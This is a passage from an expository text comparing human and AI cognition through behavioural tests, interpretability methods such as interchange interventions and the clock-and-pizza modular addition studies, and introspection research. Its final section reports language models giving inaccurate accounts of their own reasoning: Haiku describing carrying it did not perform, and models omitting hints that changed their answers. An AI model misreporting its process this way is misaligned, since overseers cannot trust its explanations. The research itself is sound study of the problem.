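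People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but agreed less about which items were hard, with a correlation of 0.15. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, agreement about quality rose to 0.69 on a measure that compares rankings, while agreement about difficulty stayed low, at 0.09. The models had particular trouble with consistency, where about 75% of items counted as hard for them, compared with 51% for people. Coherence items were hard more often for people (57%) than for the models (35%).

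Two things weaken this apparently strong evidence of different processes. An average over three experts is bound to be noisy, and noise in a measure lowers its correlation with anything else. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the leading systems. The contrast between consistency and coherence is harder to dismiss as noise, because each percentage comes from 1,600 items.

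### Cases where two cues conflict

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so it doesn't reveal which of the two a system relies on. In a 2019 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. People nearly always classified these pictures by shape, while the standard networks of the time more often classified them by texture.

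Such a test can show that a judgement does not depend on one cue alone. It is less useful for measuring how much each cue matters, because it forces a choice. A network that uses both shape and texture, but relies slightly more on texture, could answer "elephant" nearly every time. Tom Burgert and colleagues raised objections of this kind in 2025 and removed one cue at a time instead. They concluded that the older networks relied mainly on small pieces of shape, such as the curve of an ear, and that newer designs relied on these less heavily. The original finding that those networks judged differently from people still stands, but the popular summary that networks rely on texture and people on shape was probably too simple.

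### New kinds of input

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example of Owen Flanagan's in which a computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gives back the same numbers. Anybody would guess that it copies its input. Given 6, however, it answers 126. It has been calculating

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*,

and the long product is zero for each of the first five numbers. A sixth input is enough to rule out copying. But no input at all will distinguish this rule from one that ends in + (2*n* − *n*) instead of + *n*, since the two always give the same result. Only a difference in time, or a look inside, could do that.

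Neural networks can differ in the same way even when they come from the same training procedure. Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2020) trained a hundred copies of BERT, an early language network, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random details of the training. On ordinary test sentences, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The researchers then tried a kind of sentence pair that is rare in the training examples. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On pairs like this, some copies were never right and the best was right 66% of the time. Many had evidently learned to answer "yes" when the second sentence only reuses words from the first. This shortcut works well on ordinary examples, so the usual test hadn't revealed it.

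Current language models handle such sentences easily, but the cause of the failure remains, because developers still choose between models largely by their scores on fixed sets of questions. Testing two systems with equal scores on a new kind of input can show that they were using different rules. If they agree on the new input too, that doesn't prove they share a rule, since they might disagree on the next kind.

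### Inputs that only one system treats as the same

Every classifier throws information away. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light to a person, although an instrument can easily tell them apart. Such pairs, called *metamers*, show what information a system throws away.

Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks that recognize pictures or sounds. They began with noise and adjusted it until the activations in one layer of the network matched those for a natural picture, say of a dog. From that layer on, the network processes both images the same way and gives the same answer. If people ignored the same things as the network, they should have seen a dog too. But when the metamers were matched at later layers, people often couldn't recognize them.

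People often failed to recognize a network's metamers, which are images made to produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of the network. The person and the network therefore can't be keeping the same information up to that stage, even if they agree on every natural photograph. The networks also often failed to recognize one another's metamers. Each had apparently learned to ignore things the task didn't require it to ignore. All of these networks date from before 2023, so the exact results may not carry over to current ones. Making the metamers requires access to a network's activations, though the test itself is purely behavioural.

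### Language models that agree with people

Studies of language models now use several of these tests at once. One, on news headlines, resembles the earlier example of the librarian and the program that rate websites. Researchers writing in Scientific American asked leading language models to rate the reliability of headlines, name their criteria and justify their ratings. They say a person may draw on a source's history and on whether a claim fits the way events usually unfold. They conclude that models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning".

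A larger experiment of the same kind compared six language models with nonexperts and with two organizations that rate news outlets professionally. The models and the nonexperts followed the same procedure, choosing criteria, retrieving content from the outlet's site and writing a justification. The models' verdicts largely agreed with the organizations', but the models consistently chose different criteria from the nonexperts and rated outlets differently depending on the outlets' politics.

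People and models choose different criteria, which is evidence that they differ. It is weaker evidence about how either of them reached the verdict, because a person or a model can choose "transparency" from a list and then decide on some other basis. "No resemblance" is therefore a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Researchers would learn more by changing the site, for instance by giving an unreliable outlet a sober layout and careful prose, and seeing whose verdict changes.

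Earlier researchers had found that language models' ratings of how wrong various acts are correlate very highly with people's. Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) changed a word or two in such scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal, such as whether someone sets traps for rats or for stray cats. People's ratings shifted with the meaning, while the models' ratings stayed much closer to those they had given the original versions.

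The result is good evidence that the earlier agreement depended partly on familiar wording. It also shows that agreement on one set of scenarios is a poor basis for predicting agreement on another. It doesn't show that the models ignored the meaning, because someone could understand a changed scenario and still consider it nearly as bad as the original.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding showed that Centaur, one of the models they tested, can often predict people's choices in psychology experiments even when researchers remove or change the instructions. They removed the instructions from several tasks. In one version they also removed the description of what was happening, which left little but the record of choices. In another they added a rule that the answer must always be the letter J.

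Someone who has picked the left-hand slot machine eight times running will probably pick it again, and an observer could predict this from the record of choices without knowing the rules of the game. The first two changes show that the instructions weren't always necessary for a good prediction, so Centaur's success doesn't prove that it understood them. The result with the letter J is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur was trained only to predict what people did, and one would expect it to ignore a rule that no participant had obeyed. Neither result shows what Centaur does when the instructions are present and matter to the prediction.

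### A difference in reasoning or in assumptions

Mistakes in reasoning about causes should be especially revealing, because people make characteristic ones. For example, suppose only rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn, either is certain to wet it, and each has a 50% chance of occurring on any night, independently of the other. If the lawn is wet, the chance that it rained is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. Someone who then learns that the sprinkler was on should lower this to 50%, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. Psychologists call this adjustment *explaining away*. People typically adjust too little, and they also tend to treat the two causes as connected when nothing suggests that they are.

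In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (ICLR 2026), Dettki, Wu and Rehder gave 11 causal judgement tasks of this form to people and to more than 20 language models. Most of the models didn't show the two human biases, and they followed the rules of probability for the stated causes more closely than people did. The researchers also replaced familiar content with abstract terms and added irrelevant text. Many models were less affected by these changes when they wrote out their reasoning first.

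Dettki and colleagues suggest that people were allowing for causes that nobody had mentioned, which could make a single process look like two different ones. If a leaking pipe also has a 50% chance of wetting the lawn, the chance of rain given a wet lawn becomes 0.5 / 0.875, or 57%. It still falls to 50% when one learns that the sprinkler was on, but the drop is now 7 percentage points instead of 17, even though the rule of inference is the same.

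People and models may therefore differ in how they represent the situation, in how they reason about it, or in both. This is Anderson's problem again, but here an experiment can help distinguish the possibilities. If the instructions convincingly ruled out every other cause, people who had only been making different assumptions should start to explain away properly, while those who reason differently should not.

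### Evidence that models and people learn alike

Some careful comparisons reach the opposite conclusion. Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman (2025), at Brown University, studied how people learn logical rules. The learner sees a set of objects of different shapes, colours and sizes and guesses which belong to an invented category. The learner then sees the right answers and moves on to another set. The hidden rule might be "blue or round", or something harder that depends on the other objects in the set. The task records how the guesses change from set to set as well as the final answers, so a model has much more to match.

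The best existing account of these guesses was a program that builds possible rules from a few logical concepts, such as "and", "or" and "not". It uses probability theory to favour rules that are simple and fit the examples so far. Across four experiments, language models matched people's guesses at least as well as this program did, even though psychologists had designed it for such tasks and the models had only their general training.

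That finding is hard to reconcile with the view that language models always reach humanlike answers by some unrelated method, because a model that relied only on familiar wording should do badly with an invented category whose rule it has to work out from examples. But the finding doesn't show that people and the models use the same process. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman also found that the language models and the program made different predictions about which rules a learner would infer, so the models probably weren't running the program's procedure in another form. So at least two different processes fit the human guesses about equally well. To choose between them, an experimenter would need sets of objects for which the processes infer rules that give different answers.

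## What can be learned by looking inside

Looking inside a system gives an experimenter another way to choose between rival accounts of how it works. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read its activations while it processes an input, or change some of them and let the network continue. Reading an activation shows what information it contains, but only changing it shows whether the network uses that information.

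### From "there" to "used"

Researchers call the first method *decoding*. Suppose a network takes in a number one digit at a time and outputs whether it is divisible by 3. A researcher records the network's final activation for several thousand numbers, labels each number odd or even, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier also works on numbers it wasn't trained on, the activation contains information about whether the number is odd or even.

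The classifier may well succeed, because the network has just read the last digit, which determines whether a number is odd. But whether a number is odd has no bearing on whether it is divisible by 3, so the network may carry this information without using it.

To find out, the researcher has to intervene, for example by shifting the activation from its usual value for odd numbers to its usual value for even ones and checking whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer doesn't depend on that part of the activation. If it does, the result is harder to interpret, because the shift might have put the network into a state that no real input produces. Copying part of the network's state from another real input is safer, though even this can create combinations that never occur naturally.

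### One swap, step by step

The computer scientist Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this kind of copying into a test of whether a simple algorithm describes a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. The basic operation is an *interchange intervention*, or swap.

Suppose the network receives 4,825, whose digits add up to 19, and answers "no". The researcher suspects that the network adds the digits and that, after the first two, a certain group of units holds the running total, 12. The researcher then gives it 5,021, whose digits add up to 8, and it answers "no" again. After the first two digits of this number, the running total should be 5.

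The researcher runs 4,825 again, stops after two digits, replaces the activity of those units with their activity from 5,021, and lets the network continue. If the units hold the total and the network uses it, the network should continue adding from 5. The remaining digits, 2 and 5, bring the total to 12, so it should answer "yes", although neither number produced that answer on its own. If the network still answers "no", the researcher has the wrong units or the wrong algorithm.

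A single correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, defines an algorithm as a *causal abstraction* of a network if swapping the algorithm's variables always gives the same output as swapping the network's matching internal states. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. In this example, units that the network ignores would still score about 56%, because the original answer and the predicted one are often both "no", so a score of 60% would be poor evidence.

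Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the network adds digits. If it carried remainders instead, the swap would replace a remainder of 0 with a remainder of 2. The next digit would then make 22, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the last would make 15, which leaves 0, so the answer would again be "yes". Each digit total has only one remainder, so carrying remainders is a causal abstraction of adding digits. The reverse isn't true, because a remainder of 0 could correspond to a total of 12 or 21. A perfect score shows that an algorithm describes the network at some level of detail, but a more detailed description may also be correct.

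The total may also be spread over many units that have other functions. *Causal Abstraction* therefore describes a version of the test that translates the activations into new coordinates, makes the swap there and translates the result back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits an automatic search for such coordinates with making these tests practical on large language models.

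### Adding on a clock face

The best-known example of networks that give the same answers by apparently different steps involves *modular addition*, which is how people add hours. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this on a "clock" of 59 numbers, and argued that some of them add by rotating angles and others by averaging positions.

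Both kinds of network place the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees from the top and 6 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, the position of 2. Zhong and colleagues call this method of adding by rotation the Clock algorithm.

The other method, the Pizza algorithm, finds the midpoint of the straight line between 6 and 8. This point is inside the circle, on the line from 7 through the centre to 1. The midpoints for 12 and 2 and for 11 and 3 are on the same line, because all these pairs add up to 2. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, and the network only has to find which line is nearest to the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

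The two methods need different operations. The Clock adds two angles, which in this form requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with *attention*, which controls how much each item in the input affects the others. The Pizza takes an average, which requires only addition followed by something like taking an absolute value, and ordinary units do this easily. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that every item counted equally, the network they examined used the Pizza algorithm, while the network with ordinary attention used the Clock.

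The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Every line passes through the centre, so the midpoint can't show which sum is right. This also shows up in the scores that a network gives to each possible answer *c* for two numbers *a* and *b*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

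Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the second formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every *c*, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest, only by how much. The factor is about 0.87 for 6 and 8, 0.5 for 11 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7.

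### How Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart

Both networks always gave the right sum, so you couldn't tell them apart by their final answers. Zhong and colleagues first measured how the score for an answer responded to a tiny change in the position of each number. Averaging treats the two numbers alike, so the responses should match, whereas under the Clock algorithm they generally shouldn't. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other.

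They then measured how much the score for the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. On their scale, 0 means that the difference explains all the variation in the score, and 1 means that it explains none. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other, as expected from the two formulas.

The third test was an intervention in which Zhong and colleagues removed some of a network's circles. The networks use several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle aren't opposite on the next. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network needed only three to get every sum right. This is the most convincing of the tests,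 because the Pizza network failed in the way its supposed weakness predicts.

One of the tests didn't require looking inside the networks, because it used their scores, which are outputs. The two networks are therefore weakly equivalent only if "output" means the final answer and not the scores behind it. The two algorithms also don't cover everything Zhong and colleagues found. Only about a third of their single-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the rest used lines or more complicated curves.

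### Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two networks follow the same general strategy after all. It resembles the *Chinese Remainder Theorem*, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

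Each circle in the network provides a clue of this kind. The clues can't be exact remainders because 59 is prime, so each unit responds to a band of neighbouring numbers on its circle. A few circles are enough to pick out the answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and they found about this many in trained networks of several designs.

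They compare the shared strategy to a standard way of searching through linked items, which one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. They accept that the clock and pizza circuits can compute their clues in very different ways. This fits most of what Zhong and colleagues found, and the two groups disagree mainly about how coarse a description can be and still count as "the algorithm".

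McCracken and colleagues place their strategy at Marr's computational level, which covers what a system computes and why. This seems wrong, because a program that adds two numbers and subtracts 59 when the total is too large computes the same thing without using any clues. The strategy is better understood as a coarse description of the process, just as "keep a tally that preserves the remainder" describes both adding digits and carrying remainders.

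In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further, concluding that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They studied how the first layer after attention arranges the pairs of numbers in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The network thought to rotate angles also showed the flat disc of midpoints that characterizes the Pizza algorithm. More than 99% of the variation in the group of units they examined lay in two dimensions, as expected from averaging.

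This contradicts Zhong and colleagues on one step, and the evidence for it is good, but it doesn't show that the networks are the same in every respect. Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found small but statistically reliable differences between those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. The difference was much larger on the first test described above, which compares the responses to the two numbers, although its results didn't always distinguish the two types. They also found that a few units in networks with ordinary attention do respond to the sum itself, as rotation would require.

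The dispute continues, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) still counts the pizza as a separate computation, though it reports that none of its networks used it. It also shows that networks using the same algorithm can differ in how widely they spread the computation across their units. With a standard training method, the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in a layer carried the computation. Giving every unit a learning signal of the same size raised this to about 254, while accuracy on new sums fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks that spread the computation widely coped better when the researchers deleted units at random, but those that concentrated it learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

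Someone who says that two of these networks add "differently" therefore has to say whether they differ in overall strategy, in the arrangement of the numbers, or in how many units they use to add. They also have to say which stage of the network they mean, since the first layer can look alike in two networks whose final scores differ. Finally, they have to say how large a difference must be to count, because with hundreds of networks even a trivial difference can be statistically reliable.

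### The same picture from different networks

Networks might settle on similar methods for modular addition, because each input has a single right answer. Drawing a picture leaves them more freedom. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, compares small networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a dot and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations from them over many generations. The others learned by the usual method, adjusting their weights until they reproduced the same pictures.

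For example, the two kinds of network draw nearly the same skull, but varying one weight in the bred network may open and close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. Varying one weight in the trained network tends to distort the picture in ways that don't correspond to any part of the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization *fractured*, because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate pieces, and *entangled*, because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

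*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes how two networks can match in all their ordinary outputs and still produce different outputs once someone changes their internal states.

The comparison shows that networks with the same output can be organized differently inside, but it is less clear how far this result extends. A network that draws a single picture never faces a new case, so nothing in its training rewards an orderly arrangement. The bred networks also had an unusual history. Visitors kept choosing among pictures that differed by small random changes, which would tend to favour networks in which small changes produce sensible new pictures. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same disorder and that it limits how well they handle new situations. However, large models train on millions of varied examples, which rewards reusing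 what has been learned much more than training on a single picture does.

Changing one weight at a time can also make a network look more disorderly than it is, because a property that seems irregular when described weight by weight may be regular in other coordinates. Similarly, a straight diagonal road looks like a jumble of steps to someone who can only travel north or east.

### Many explanations for one small network

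Researchers who look for the right coordinates may find more than one set that works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two middle layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are many ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One is to check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The intermediate steps differ. For example, when both inputs are true, the first method's conditions "at least one is true" and "both are true" hold, but neither of the second method's conditions does.

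Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that still gave every right answer when they removed everything else. They found 85 such parts. On average, there were about 536 ways to label each part's units as logical steps that fitted the activity, making 45,543 explanations in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps gave the predicted result every time. They found 159 such places, with at least one for each algorithm.

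The totals need careful interpretation because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm but put it in different parts of the network. Many of the 45,702 explanations therefore differ in where a step happens, not in what the step is. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise, so there are only 12 ways to copy a state from one input into a run on a different one. The 59-number clock has 3,481 inputs and more than 12 million ways to do this, so an incorrect explanation has far more chances to fail.

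In another experiment that supports this point, they trained networks of the same size on several logical tasks at once, and the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. But when they widened the middle layers from two units to five, the typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 adequate parts in its last few layers alone. Nobody has shown that the problem goes away in large language models, but these tasks are too simple for the counts to indicate how serious it is there.

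### When the mapping does the work

A more basic difficulty is that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves.

The reason is roughly that the arithmetic can be built into an unrestricted mapping. Suppose the network that tests for divisibility by 3 is in a different state after every possible pair of opening digits. To show that it adds digits, a researcher has to replace the state for "total 12" with the state for "total 5" and get the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the mapping is unrestricted, the researcher can look up a state that leads to that answer and define it as "total 5". The network then passes the test whether or not it adds digits. Anderson's argument about mental images used a similar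 translation, which also worked only if no distinctions were lost.

The usual reply to the claim that a brick wall carries out every computation is that the mapping from wall to computation must also hold for other inputs. The result also weakens this reply, because a sufficiently complicated mapping can meet that requirement. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score with such a mapping on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all.

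The obvious response is to restrict the mapping. Most researchers allow only *linear* mappings, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it. Such mappings are too simple to do much arithmetic of their own. But the restriction is justified only if networks store information in a way that linear mappings can find. The circles used for modular addition show that this is partly true. A linear mapping can pick out the flat plane that contains a circle, but it can't turn the circle into a straight line with 1, 2 and 3 in order. Someone who looked only for such a line would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the numbers.

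Another response is to allow more complicated mappings but prefer the simplest account that fits. Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated mapping. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation even in their tiny network, and they ask whether anyone should dismiss a completely different account because it needs one more unit.

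A third response is to fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others, preferably of a different kind. A mapping that had only memorized the right states would fail. A powerful mapping might still pass by learning the task itself, so researchers should also try the same procedure on an untrained network. If the score is just as good there, the result is not evidence of what the trained network learned. These two checks seem more useful than a general preference for simplicity, because each can show that a particular explanation is wrong.

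Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. An engineer correcting a network's mistakes may need only an account that predicts the effects of a change, and several accounts might do that equally well. This is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether two systems take the same steps. If two networks each fit both methods of computing "exclusive or", the tests can't show whether they use the same one.

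A comparison can still be informative if researchers test both systems the same way. Suppose they use linear mappings and the same new inputs for two networks, and digit addition predicts the results of 98% of swaps in one network and 60% in the other. This is good evidence that the networks differ at that level of detail, though it doesn't prove that the first network only adds digits.

### Why brains are harder to test

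Researchers can't yet make this comparison between a network and a person. Brain scanners record the combined activity of very large numbers of cells, so they mostly provide evidence of the first kind, that information is present. Researchers can disturb a patch of the brain with magnetic pulses through the skull, and surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain directly while treating patients with epilepsy. This can show that a region matters for a task, but it affects many cells at once. Nobody can record the state of a person's brain while they think of one number, then copy part of it back while they think of another.

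Researchers comparing a person with a machine can therefore get more direct evidence about the machine. They can delete all but one of a network's circles and count the sums it then gets wrong. For a person, they rely mainly on response times, mistakes, fairly coarse brain recordings and what the person says. Someone who works out the time six hours after eight o'clock may say that they added to get 14 and took away 12, but a researcher can't replace the 14 in that person's head with another number to check.

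## How far a system can report its own process

Psychologists have good evidence that people's explanations of how they reached a judgement are often wrong, even when sincere. Researchers have found similar errors in language models, but with a model they can compare the explanation with what happened inside it.

### How people explain their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied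 that it could have mattered when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using common beliefs about what affects such choices, like the belief that a finer knit makes a better stocking. They also found that outsiders who only read about an experiment often named the same influences as the people who had taken part. If someone who never made the judgement can give the same explanation, it probably doesn't come from looking inward.

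The stockings experiment shows less than it seems to, because each person saw only one arrangement and so couldn't have discovered the effect of position by comparing arrangements. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. Someone who did this could truthfully say "I looked at each pair and the last one seemed best" without knowing that its position had made them more likely to choose it. People can therefore report some of their steps correctly while being wrong about what influenced them.

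In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a conjuring trick to swap it for the other one. People detected no more than 26% of these swaps, even counting those who mentioned their suspicions afterwards. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect the researchers call *choice blindness*. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

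The earrings can't have been the reason for his choice. He may have been sincerely describing what he liked about the photograph in front of him, which is easier than explaining his original choice. The researchers also found that people explained swapped and unswapped choices with similar detail and confidence. It is therefore hard to trust an explanation just because it sounds specific, though this doesn't prove that people also invent their ordinary explanations.

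### When people's reports are reliable

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports in *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993). They argued that people can accurately report the information they are attending to if they do so during the task or very soon afterwards. They advised experimenters to have people say whatever is going through their minds, without asking them to explain their actions.

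Someone multiplying 36 by 24 in their head, for example, might think aloud, "four sixes are 24, carry the 2, four threes are 12, so that's 144", then add 720 to get 864. They need each intermediate result for the next step, so it has to stay in mind long enough to report. An experimenter can also check the report against the person's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 2 will get 124 instead of 144, and a final answer of 844.

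Reports are less reliable when the process is fast and practised, because it leaves no intermediate results in mind. A person who recognizes a dog at a glance can report that it is a dog, but not how they recognized it. Delay also makes reports worse. Asking for reasons can change the process, because the person has to work out an explanation as well as do the task. On this account, the interviewers in the stockings study asked the kind of question that people answer badly.

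In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) similarly think that people do have genuine introspection, but mostly of slow, step-by-step thinking. A librarian could therefore report a good deal about how she assessed a website over ten minutes, but very little about how she dismissed one at a glance.

### How a language model explained a sum

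The closest parallel in a machine comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the network from features that are easier to interpret, traced how the features affected one another, and checked the result by changing some of them in the original network.

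They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the two together give 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Dehaene and Naccache say that such a report has "little to do with" how the model reached the result. That is slightly too strong, because one of the paths does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the researchers found a rough estimate instead of the carrying that Haiku described.

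Training on human text would produce this mismatch between how a model calculates and how it explains the calculation. When a model learns to predict what follows "36 + 59 =", any change to its weights that makes 95 more likely is an improvement, whatever method the model uses. It gets better at predicting what follows "How did you work that out?" by matching what people write, and people write about carrying the one. Nothing in this training compares the explanation with the calculation, so a model could learn to explain addition perfectly and still be unable to add.

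Haiku's explanation is therefore much like those that Nisbett and Wilson described, since it gives a common belief about how such answers come about. One difference is that a person who says they carried the one probably did, because they learned the method and the explanation in the same lessons.

### Later tests of self-explanation

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test similar to the stockings experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. When the hint made a model change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Because the researchers could see each model's answer without the hint, they had better evidence that the hint influenced a particular answer than Nisbett and Wilson had about what influenced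 any one shopper. Newer models have replaced both, and their percentages may differ.

Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues got a more encouraging result the same year. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats according to randomly generated preferences, which might, for example, count natural light twice as much as quiet. They then asked the model how much weight it gave to each property. Its answers matched the real weights fairly well, and became more accurate after further training on accurate answers, even for kinds of choice that this training hadn't covered.

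Because the weights were random, the model couldn't have got them from what people usually say about flats. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes report what its judgements depend on, but not that it can report the steps it follows, since many different procedures would give light twice the weight of quiet. The improvement after training suggests that some poor reports come from a lack of practice.

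### Finding what a model is poised to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activations that its reports come from. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes very slightly.

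The researchers start with the activation at one layer and calculate how a tiny change to it would affect the activation at the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. The last activation determines the score of every word that could come next, so this gives the effect of the change on every word that the model could say. They then average over a thousand passages of text:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h),

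where h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation at the last one. Applying J to a new activation and converting the result into scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging across passages separates a general tendency from an effect specific to one passage. Suppose a small push in a certain direction changes the score for "rugby" by 3, 2 and 4 in three passages, and the score for "blue" by 6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens links that direction with "rugby" and not with "blue".

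The words the lens lists often appear in neither the text nor the answer. In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model copied the sentence, and the top words in the lens changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" across successive layers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the verbalizable part of the activations the *J-space*. It consists of combinations of a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25 at once. It accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, where variance measures how much the activations differ from one input to another. A part with a small share of the variance can still have a large influence.

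### What the verbalizable part controls

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, and the model said "rugby" instead.

To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest, the researchers split the model's whole representation of a concept in two. The part inside the J-space had about 6 or 7% of the variance, and the remainder had about 93%. They then swapped one part at a time, at equal strength. Swapping the J-space part brought the new word into the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A word among the top five isn't always the one the model says, so these figures overstate how often the report itself would change.

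The comparison is also partly circular, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The results for unspoken steps are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal, and "spider" appears in the lens although the model never says it. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 90 such problems, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant part of the J-space at its original values.

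This is close to what Ericsson and Simon would predict, since the results the model needs for a further step are also the ones it can put into words. It may also help explain the mistake about 36 + 59. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A model might have access to these totals but not to how it produced each one, just as most adults know that nine threes are 27 but can't say how they remember it. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and tools.

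### Judgements that don't need it

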